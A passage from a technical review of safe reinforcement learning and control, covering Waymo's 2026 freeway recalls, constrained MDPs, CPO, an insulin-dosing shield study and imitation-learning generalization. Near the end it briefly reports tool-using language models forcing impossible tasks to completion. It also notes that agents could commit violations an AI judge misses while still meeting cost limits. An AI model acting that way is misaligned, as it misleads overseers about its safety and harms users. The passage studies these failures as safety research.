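Another approach extends reachability analysis to hazards that nobody can write as a formula. The robot learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and a filter searches those predictions for dangerous outcomes. This could cover spills or burnt food as well as collisions. But Sinha and colleagues note that such models struggle to predict things they have not seen. A guarantee based on such a model would hold only where its predictions were right, and the designer could not state that range in advance as a simple number. Sinha and colleagues also leave open whether a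 single set of methods can handle both physical and semantic safety.

### Operational design domains

Makers of self-driving cars also declare an operational design domain, the circumstances in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as certain cities, types of road, speeds and weather. This resembles a control engineer's declared set, but the evidence for safety within it is different. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on a safety case, a structured argument from test results and other evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. It has no proof covering everything that could happen on a permitted road.

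Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 show what can go wrong. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes two groups of incidents that spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The report gives two possible causes for the May incidents: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

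Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

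On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

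Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a software fault Waymo had already fixed. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, the company had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways. California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

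Waymo in effect removed freeways from its declared set. It had made a similar change in May, when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 driving systems that could let a car enter standing water. As an interim remedy, Waymo further restricted driving according to the weather. Engineers can shrink the domain quickly, without fully understanding the fault, but a smaller domain, like the longer braking distance, also rules out trips that would have gone well.

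The freeway incidents differ from the wet-road example because freeways were inside the domain and there is no sign that the cars' brakes or steering behaved unexpectedly. The cars had to work out from signs and cones that a lane they could normally use had become a banned state. Barrier functions can keep a car out of a region once somebody has marked it, but they can't recognize a closure. Recognizing one is closer to the semantic end of Sinha and colleagues' scale. It is also a generalization problem, since crews lay out each closure differently and a software fix has to work on layouts that engineers have never seen.

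Over the same period, Waymo's crash record looked very good. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its operating cities. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports an independent study that also found fewer crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

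The 82% figure is compatible with California's decision. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, and its data end before the autumn incidents. More importantly, it counts crashes, so a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles and no injuries to the record, even though it has violated a safety requirement and put workers at risk.

A car also needs a safe way to leave its domain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash that happened after a Waymo decided to stop just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. In Miami, a passenger reported that construction had led the car to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp. Stopping is the usual fallback policy for a vehicle, but a predictive filter's backup plan must end in an invariant set. Stopping in a parking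 space normally meets that requirement, but stopping in a freeway lane with traffic approaching from behind does not.

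## How reinforcement learning limits expected cost

A designer who declares a set has to specify how hard the wind may blow or how well the brakes will grip. When nobody knows this, developers often train the agent in a simulator and limit its average cost instead. For the delivery drone, each step inside the hospital's no-fly zone might add one point to the cost. The developers would then train for the policy that delivers best while averaging no more than one point per flight.

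### Constrained Markov decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a reward $r_t$ at each step and also incurs a cost $C_t$. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$ is the expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t C_t\right]$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is a limit the designer chooses. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

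Most algorithms also discount, multiplying the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, being inside the zone at step 200 counts only 13% as much as being there at the start, so violations late in a long flight barely affect the total.

To set a fixed penalty for each violation instead, the designer would have to know how many steps the drone would spend in the zone and how much reward it would gain by going through. Suppose a shortcut through the zone takes 20 steps and earns 10 points more than the detour, before penalties. The drone does best by always taking the shortcut if the penalty is below 0.5 points per step, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 0.5.

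*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot received a reward for running in a wide circle and a penalty for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It puts a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and repeats three steps:

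1. Run the current policy and estimate its average total cost.
2. Improve the policy on a combined score, $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$.
3. Raise the price if the average cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below.

The rule for the third step is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the limit is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the cost multiplier starts at zero. The drone takes the short cut, which has a cost of 20, so the multiplier rises by 0.19 per round. After three rounds it reaches 0.57, and the drone switches to the detour, which has zero cost. The multiplier then falls by 0.01 per round until it drops below 0.5 and the short cut becomes the better route again. If the drone always takes the better route for the current multiplier, it settles into a cycle of one round of short cuts and 19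 rounds of detours. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 1, but in one round out of 20 the current policy's cost is 20 times the limit.

Real training is smoother than this, but Achiam and colleagues did see the penalty weight lag behind changes in behaviour. In one task, the policy stayed roughly within its cost limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked before the penalty weight had risen enough to control it. Starting with a very high penalty weight kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

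### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization (CPO), which works out a new price for every update. It relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now instead of following its current policy. The cost advantage $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. CPO estimates both from runs of the current policy $\pi_k$, and looks for a new policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward advantage that satisfies

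$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C\right]\le d \quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The left side of the first condition is an estimate of the new policy's cost. The second condition keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones, because the estimate uses states that the old policy visited. One update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
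2. Estimate how a small change in each network parameter would affect reward, cost and the action probabilities.
3. Compute the change that raises reward most within both conditions.
4. Check the proposed policy against the recorded data, and shrink the change until the estimated cost is within the limit.
5. If no small change can meet the limit, ignore reward for this update and only reduce cost.

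CPO comes with a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The bound can be very loose. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is 140 above the cost limit. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 100 under any policy, so the bound adds no information.

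CPO did much better in practice than the bound suggests. In the simplest tasks, its cost followed the limit almost exactly, and it generally kept to the limit better than the Lagrangian method without losing reward. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that never breaks the limit, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose drone A stays out of the no-fly zone in 95 flights out of 100 and spends 20 steps inside it in each of the other five. Its average cost is $0.05\times 20=1$, so it complies with a limit of 1. If the short cut through the zone earns extra reward and the only alternative is the detour, the best policy under this limit takes the short cut at random in exactly 5% of flights.

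A new wind could double the number of bad flights to ten in 100, which would raise the average cost to 2. A headwind that made each crossing take 40 steps instead of 20 would also raise the average to 2, even though the drone would enter the zone no more often.

Other kinds of limit separate these cases. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven. The table applies four of them to drone A and to drone B, which clips a corner of the zone for one step on every flight:

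| Requirement | Formula | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost of at most 1 | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t C_t]\le 1$ | Complies | Complies |
| At most 5% of flights enter the zone (a chance constraint) | $P(C_t>0\text{ for some }t)\le 0.05$ | Complies | Fails |
| Total cost of at most 1 on every flight | $P(\sum_t C_t\le 1)=1$ | Fails | Complies |
| No cost at any step | $P(C_t=0)=1$ for every $t$ | Fails | Fails |

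Only the last row matches Slutzky and colleagues' definition of risk avoidance. Wachi and colleagues note that it is closely related to control barrier functions in control theory.

Expected cost is nevertheless the most convenient to train with. It adds up over steps as reward does, so reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is another reward that ordinary algorithms can maximize. A chance constraint does not add up over steps, because once the drone has entered the zone, a second step inside it makes no difference. According to Wachi and colleagues, most researchers therefore replace chance constraints with approximations.

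One such approximation uses the fact that the probability of entering the zone cannot exceed the expected number of steps inside it. A designer who wants at most 5% of flights to enter can therefore limit the average cost to 0.05. This limit is safe but strict, since Drone A already meets the 5% requirement with an average cost 20 times higher. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for discounted costs, which holds up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and notes that the two kinds of constraint are still not equivalent.

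Averages are also hard to check when violations are rare. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers must estimate expected cost from a finite number of runs. Drone A has a 36% chance of completing 20 test flights without entering the zone, in which case its measured cost would be zero.

Let $J_C(\pi;c)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in condition $c$. The limit on $J_C$ applies to the average of $J_C(\pi;c)$ over the training conditions and implies nothing about any other $c$. The Lagrange multiplier on cost stops changing when training ends, so it does not rise if a drone incurs twice the cost in a new wind.

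### Eight algorithms and one patient

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng measured how new conditions affect this kind of safety. Their simulated agent recommends insulin doses and meals every five minutes. It receives glucose readings, recent doses and upcoming meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate. The cost rises when glucose is too low or too high, and it weights low glucose more heavily, since that is more immediately dangerous.

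The study covers three kinds of treatment (type 1 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained policies with eight algorithms on a single patient. Each training run lasted five million steps, or about 17,000 simulated days, in one-day episodes with a cost limit of 100. They then tested the policies on the nine other patients in the group for seven days at a time, without further training, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

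The tests used clinical measures instead of the training cost. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index weighs how dangerous the readings are, and lower is better. The averages were:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
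| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are Lagrangian methods. Like RCPO, they subtract a penalty for violations from the reward. CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. The other methods, like CPO, build the cost limit into each update.

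Seven algorithms kept glucose in range for 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points less of the time on unseen patients than on the training patient. For CPO, that is about two and a half more hours outside the range every day. All seven met the researchers' targets on the training patient (more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5), but none met them on unseen patients. PCPO's time in range was almost the same for training and unseen patients because it never learned to control even the training patient's glucose.

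The longer tests probably don't explain the gap, since Kwon and colleagues also tested the policies on the training patient over seven days. The table reports clinical measures rather than cost, so it doesn't directly show that the policies broke their cost limit on unseen patients. But lower cost went with lower risk in the simulator, so the higher risk index suggests that cost rose too.

Even these unprotected policies ran in a simulator with simple safety checks. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks most meals when glucose is above 200 mg/dL, and limits how often the agent can intervene. The remaining failures occurred despite these checks.

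### A shield that predicts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to check the policies' recommendations during deployment. Insulin takes time to act, so a dose that looks reasonable now can cause low glucose an hour later. The shield therefore uses a learned model to predict glucose up to two hours ahead. The model combines several typical glucose patterns, weighted to fit each patient's recent data.

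At each step, the shield works like this:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours fast carbohydrates and blocks insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it switches off the predictive check, because small prediction errors in this range caused repeated overcorrection.
3. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs them with every meal option and predicts the result of each pair.
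4. It lowers the probability of any pair that would take glucose below 80 or above a similar upper threshold, which is stricter than the clinical limit of 180.

The lower threshold is 80 instead of the clinical limit of 70 to allow for prediction errors. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the prediction window. If the shield permits an action only when predicted glucose stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$, then

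$$P(\text{glucose stays at or above 70 throughout the window})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is a single subtraction. If the prediction is at least 80 and at most 10 too high, the true value is at least 80 − 10 = 70.

The theorem does not specify $\alpha$, so it has to be measured. The theorem also applies to each decision separately. A week contains 2,016 five-minute steps, so even $\alpha=0.01$ allows the prediction to miss by more than the margin about 20 times a week.

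The margin of 10 mg/dL is roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4 in the main evaluation. But in a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from about 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to about 30 for children with type 1, even after the model adapted to each patient. The theorem's proof is sound, but for those children its assumption seems unlikely to hold with high probability at a margin of 10. The assumption also failed for the vehicle on the wet road.

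### Where the shield helped and where it failed

The shield raised time in range most in type 2 patients with a pump, by 14.15 percentage points for PPO-Lag (to 92.95%) and 13.54 for CPO (to 95.05%). In type 1 patients, it raised time in range by 3.1 to 8.1 points for six algorithms and lowered it by a fraction of a point for CUP and PCPO.

For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose for every algorithm, but by less than one point for RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Glucose also became more variable with RCPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue meals caused this by suddenly raising glucose out of the dangerous range. They consider the added variability acceptable, but a clinician might disagree for TRPO-Lag, which improved time in range by only 0.67 points.

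The researchers also tried a simpler shield that applied fixed rules to current readings. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, this shield reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. Time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. With the predictive shield, the rate was 4.0% for low-glucose events and 2.4% for high-glucose events, and time in range rose to 85.8%. Prediction evidently helped the shield reduce low-glucose events without a large increase in high-glucose events.

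The predictive shield is less effective with a poor policy, because it only adjusts the policy's own probabilities, and by a finite penalty. At the mildest setting, the penalty divides the odds of an unsafe action by about 148. If the policy gave that action a 99% probability, the agent would still choose it 40% of the time. The strictest setting would make that choice very unlikely, but the other actions the policy favors might also be bad. The fixed rules could work better for PCPO because they override the policy completely.

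The shield also did not eliminate violations when the policy was good. In type 1 diabetes, the rate of low-glucose events was still 5.5% with CPO and 10.3% with CRPO. Average safety improved substantially, but these results fall well short of meeting a rule that glucose must never drop below 70.

### What wider training might change

Training on a single patient makes the test severe. The training data contain no differences between patients, so a policy can learn doses that suit one patient without learning to recognize when another needs different ones. Kwon and colleagues chose this set-up because data on individual patients are scarce, but a developer with a simulator of 30 virtual patients could train on many of them. The study shows that meeting a cost limit on one patient does not carry over to others, but not how large the gap would be after broader training.

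Training on more patients would let the agent learn that the same dose can affect patients differently. To adjust the dose, it would have to estimate the current patient's insulin sensitivity from recent readings. The policies in the study are small networks that take 14 numbers as input at each step. These include the current glucose trend and the insulin still active, but not a longer record of how the patient responded to earlier doses, so the policies might learn a cautious compromise instead of a dose for each patient.

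The cost limit would also need to change. If it applied to the average over ten patients, a policy could incur a cost of 50 on nine of them and 550 on the tenth and still average 100. A constrained Markov decision process allows a separate limit for each training patient, which would prevent this. Those limits would not cover an eleventh patient.

An earlier study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), did vary the number of training environments. It used small grid worlds with one goal cell and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, touching the lava lost 1, and running out of time earned nothing. Only the layout changed between grids, so the agents faced an easier kind of novelty than a new patient's physiology. After training on 1,000 grids, they still sometimes walked into lava on new ones, even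 though agents could perform perfectly on their training grids.

Averaging the reward estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes, as did using a classifier, trained on past catastrophes, to block actions that looked dangerous. When trained on more than 100 grids, however, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the unmodified agent, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

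In a simplified version of CoinRun, combining five agents did not significantly reduce falls into lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the mistake comes several steps before the harm. Once the agent has jumped, it cannot avoid the lava below. The reward may also explain the result. The agent lost 5 points whether it fell into lava or ran out of time, so it had little incentive to wait when a jump looked risky. A separate cost for lava would have distinguished the two failures.

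The five agents were more useful as a warning system. Each estimated the future reward, and both a low average and disagreement between the estimates helped predict a fall. Disagreement helped most when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the fall was one step away. Predictions ten steps ahead were much less accurate, which limits the system's value because an agent already in mid-air is warned too late to avoid the fall.

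Training in varied environments may help more if the agent also learns from them how uncertain to be. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a model on varied simulated environments to predict what would happen next and how reliable that prediction was. In a new environment, the agent avoided an action if at least one plausible prediction showed that it might lead to catastrophe. The agent had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptive agents in tasks such as driving and handling objects. Unlike the diabetes policies, though, it kept learning in the new environment.

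### From simulated control to language-model agents

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning co-authored by Tabitha Edith Lee, argues that this research applies directly to today's AI agents. Reinforcement learning was designed for systems that, like these agents, observe, act and receive feedback, and whose actions may have consequences much later. The paper concludes that the failures of deployed agents are "structural instances" of problems that reinforcement learning has formalized for decades, and that safety research in reinforcement learning has the tools to diagnose and address them.

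*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) examined how tool-using language models respond to errors that make their task impossible. Models trained by reinforcement learning recognized the error but still tended to force the task to completion. The paper attributes this to rewards that depend only on the outcome and give no credit for stopping. In a constrained Markov decision process, this would be a missing cost. Models trained on demonstrations instead ignored the error message, which a limit on cost would not fix by itself.

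The distinction between a penalty and a limit also applies to language-model agents. Two recent methods for training them, *RUBAS* (2026) and *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), combine scores for safety and task success into one reward. Any such combination gives safety some weight relative to task success, and Achiam and colleagues showed how sensitive the result can be to that weight. With a separate limit on safety violations, developers could state how many they would accept and let training determine the weight.

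Someone still has to define the cost. A simulator can count a drone's steps inside a no-fly zone, but it is harder to score actions that are allowed or forbidden depending on who asks, like the account changes by Meta's support assistant. *AgentDoG 1.5* uses another model to judge the agent's safety. If that model misses a kind of violation, those violations add no cost, and an agent can commit any number of them and still meet any limit.

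The argument is weakest on generalization. Lagrangian methods and CPO limit cost in the situations an agent trains in, but in the diabetes study this safety deteriorated when only the patient's physiology changed. A language-model agent's next job may involve different tools, rules and people. A predictive shield would also be harder to build for such an agent, because it would have to predict what a customer or an attacker will write next.

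## Whether safe behaviour transfers worse than competence

A limit on average cost covers only the situations an agent trains in. With new tasks, the worry is that an agent will manage the task itself but not manage it safely. Slutzky and colleagues, writing in May 2026, argue that this is partly a mathematical property of safety, which more training on the same tasks would not remove. Their argument has three steps:

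1. An agent that learns by imitation has to fit a map from tasks to policies, and training determines this map only at the training tasks.
2. The faster the right policy changes from task to task, the harder it is to work out the policy for a task that was not in training.
3. The right policy can change faster with the task if it also has to be safe.

If all three hold, safe behaviour can transfer worse than competence even when the agent copies a safe teacher perfectly on every training task.

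### Steep maps

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of this map limits how much the policy can change for a given change of task. Suppose a drone has practised one task and is then given another at distance $\rho$, measured in the parameters that describe the task. If the drone reuses the old policy, its error is at most $L\rho$.

If the Lipschitz constant is 11 times larger, the practice tasks must be 11 times closer together to give the same guarantee. That takes 11 times as many tasks if one number describes each task, and $11^3=1{,}331$ times as many if three numbers do.

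### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

with a cost of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$ per step. Everything except $Q$ is fixed, and $Q$ is the task. It specifies which deviations matter and by how much. A drone photographing a roof might have to hold its height exactly, for example, while a drone flying between two buildings must not drift sideways.

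The best policy multiplies the state by a matrix, $u_t=K(Q)x_t$, so learning to handle every task means learning the map from each task's $Q$ to $K(Q)$. This map differs between the ordinary controller, which minimizes the average cost (linear-quadratic control), and the robust controller, which minimizes the cost under the worst disturbances of limited energy (H-infinity control).

A lemma limits how steep the ordinary map can be:

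$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}})\le 2\|A\|\,\|B\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\left(1+2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right).$$

Here $\text{Lip}$ stands for the Lipschitz constant, and the norm $\|A\|$ is the most that the matrix $A$ can stretch any vector. The theorem then compares the two maps:

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{robust}})\ge\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\,\text{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

The alignment factor $\alpha$ is at most 1. It equals 1 if deviations in some direction fade slowest, respond most to the controls and take the least effort to correct. The coefficient of $\text{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}})$ has no upper limit, because it grows as $\|A\|$ shrinks, that is, as deviations fade faster without any control.

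The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Stability margin.** $\|A\|$ must be less than $1/(1+\sqrt2+\sqrt2\,\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)$. If $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are both 1, this limit is about 0.26, so every deviation must shrink to about a quarter of its size per step without control.
- **Symmetry.** $A$, $B$ and $D$ are symmetric, and they commute with one another and with $R$. The system then splits into separate one-dimensional systems.
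- **Alignment regularity.** In at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$, neither $A$ nor $D$ is zero.

The proof of the theorem uses the split into one-dimensional systems, each of which has an exact robust solution. This makes it possible to calculate the slope of the robust map at a task for which disturbances do the most damage along the aligned direction. The proof then divides this slope by the lemma's limit for the ordinary map.

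### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state variable shows where the steepness comes from. This example combines the one-dimensional robust solution from the proof with the standard equation for the ordinary controller, and does not appear in the paper itself.

Let $x$ be the drone's sideways distance from its route, with

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$$

and a cost of $qx^2+u^2$ per step. The task is the number $q$, which is higher when the job demands more precision. The policy is $u=kx$, and the two controllers use the gains

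$$k_{\text{robust}}=-\min\left\{\frac{q}{1-a},\,a\right\},\qquad k_{\text{ordinary}}=-\frac{ap}{1+p},$$

where $p$ is the positive solution of $p=q+a^2p/(1+p)$. Suppose $a=0.1$, so that 90% of any deviation disappears in one step without control. The gains, without their minus signs, are:

| Task $q$ | Robust gain | Ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| 0.09 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
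| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

A gain of 0.1 cancels the remaining deviation. The robust controller reaches this gain at $q=0.09$, while the ordinary controller reaches only half of it at $q=1$. Against random gusts, correction is hardly worth the effort because most of each deviation disappears without it. But a worst-case opponent keeps pushing in the same direction, so what remains of each push adds to the next, and correction becomes worthwhile at a much lower $q$.

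The robust gain has a maximum slope of $1/(1-a)\approx 1.11$. The ordinary gain has a maximum slope of $a/(1-a^2)\approx 0.101$, at $q=0$. The robust map is therefore 11 times steeper. The theorem guarantees a factor of only 1.67, mainly because the lemma bounds the ordinary map's slope by 0.6, about six times its true maximum.

Suppose a learner has seen only the tasks $q=0$ and $q=0.5$ and draws a straight line between them. At $q=0.09$, its error is 0.082 on the robust map and 0.0023 on the ordinary one, a 36-fold difference. Some of this difference arises because the robust gain covers a larger range over that interval, but dividing each error by its map's range still leaves about a 12-fold gap.

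### Three experiments

In each of three experiments, Slutzky and colleagues trained one student to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate an ordinary teacher that ignored safety. They measured how well each student reproduced its teacher's actions.

For linear control and the quadcopter, the error score is 10,000 times the squared difference from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output. A score of 100 corresponds to a typical error of 10%. For the language model, the score is the percentage of actions that don't exactly match the teacher's.

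| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, infinite-sample case | Robust | 1.21 | 1265.53 |
| | Ordinary | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear control, finite-sample case | Robust | 2.16 | 4018.10 |
| | Ordinary | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Handles pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Ordinary | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
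| | Ordinary | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In the infinite-sample case, the student receives the teacher's exact matrix $K$ for each training task, which is all it could learn from unlimited demonstrations. The students trained on 64,000 tasks with ten state variables each. The robust teacher's student fitted its training tasks better than the other student, but its typical error on unseen tasks was about 36%, compared with 4% for the other student. Too few demonstrations per task cannot explain this gap.

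The finite-sample students trained on 800 tasks, with 400 example states for each. The researchers also repeated both versions with larger systems. The robust student always did much worse than the ordinary student on unseen tasks, but the gap narrowed in the infinite-sample version, from 89 times the ordinary student's error with ten state variables to 31 times with twenty. With twenty, the robust student also had about four times the ordinary student's error on the training tasks, so the two no longer imitated familiar tasks equally well.

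The quadcopter students learned from 3,000 state-action pairs. One safe teacher had trained with a large penalty for entering or approaching a cube, and the other against a second network that chose the most harmful pushes. The researchers kept only the runs in which the students fitted their training data almost perfectly. On unseen targets, the typical error was 12% for students of the cube-avoiding teacher, 14% for students of the teacher trained against pushes, and 5% for students of the ordinary teacher.

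In the language-model experiment, the teacher, GPT-5.2, demonstrated office tasks in customer-management software, such as creating an account for a new client. The safe version of the teacher had seven rules in its instructions, including one to warn the user before saving personal data and another to warn them before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student was Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It learned from 24 kinds of task and was tested on six others. It never saw the rules, so it had to infer them from the demonstrations.

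Moving to unseen jobs raised its error by about 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and 1.2 points with the ordinary one.

### Steepness and difficulty

These results fit the theory, but a steep map is not always hard to learn. The map $k=1000q$ is extremely steep, yet a learner that fits a straight line can learn it exactly from two training tasks. The Lipschitz constant also reflects only the steepest part of a map. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in for generalization and rely on earlier research to connect the two.

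In the one-dimensional example, safe behaviour can even transfer better than competence. If every task has $q$ between 0.1 and 1, the robust gain is always 0.1, so a learner can reuse the gain from a single task on all the others. The ordinary gain still varies with $q$, and linear interpolation between the gains at $q=0.1$ and $q=1$ gives a value about 20% too low at $q=0.4$.

The theorem also doesn't always show that the robust map is steeper, because its coefficient can be less than 1. In one set of tests, Slutzky and colleagues used eight values of $\|A\|$ and kept the other quantities in the coefficient fixed. The coefficient was below 1 for half of these values. To address this, they estimated the two Lipschitz constants directly from thousands of tasks per system. The robust map was consistently steeper, both in these tests and in 90 experiments with random systems that did not have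 to meet the theorem's assumptions. These results are convincing for linear control, although they are evidence from samples rather than a proof.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns only the best possible robust controller. In practice, an agent usually only has to be safe enough, and a policy that achieves this may be much easier to learn. A drone in the one-dimensional example could use a gain of 0.1 for every task, and its worst-case cost per unit of gust energy would never exceed the minimum by more than 0.01. That policy requires no generalization across tasks. Larger systems may have no such simple compromise, but the theorem does not rule one out.

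### Imitation error and safety violations

The imitation errors that Slutzky and colleagues compare don't measure how much less safe an agent has become, as the one-dimensional example illustrates. At $q=0.09$, the learner that drew a straight line copies the safe teacher badly, using only 18% of the correct robust gain, but its worst-case cost is just 7% above the minimum. That makes it slightly safer than a perfect copy of the ordinary controller, whose worst-case cost would be 9% above the minimum.

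The opposite can happen near a no-fly zone, where a slightly wrong thrust may be enough to take the drone inside. The quadcopter results don't show how often this would occur, because the researchers tested the students on states from the teacher's flights instead of letting them fly. The test therefore didn't measure how many cubes the students would have hit or how their errors would have compounded.

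The score in the language-model experiment requires an exact match, so a suitable warning in different words counts as an error. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions over the whole dataset and the ordinary teacher took 2,349. If the extra 324 actions were warnings, they made up about 12% of the safe teacher's actions. The safe student's error on unseen jobs was only 9 points higher than the ordinary student's, so different wording could in principle account for the entire gap. The set-up includes programs that automatically check compliance with the rules, and their results for the students would help settle whether it does.

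Studies that count violations find many among competent agents. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, describes SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark that checks recordings of simulated robots against safety rules. Robot policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In another set of simulated tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. These figures don't show whether safety declines more than competence on new tasks, so they don't test the argument directly.

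### When a small change of task requires a different route

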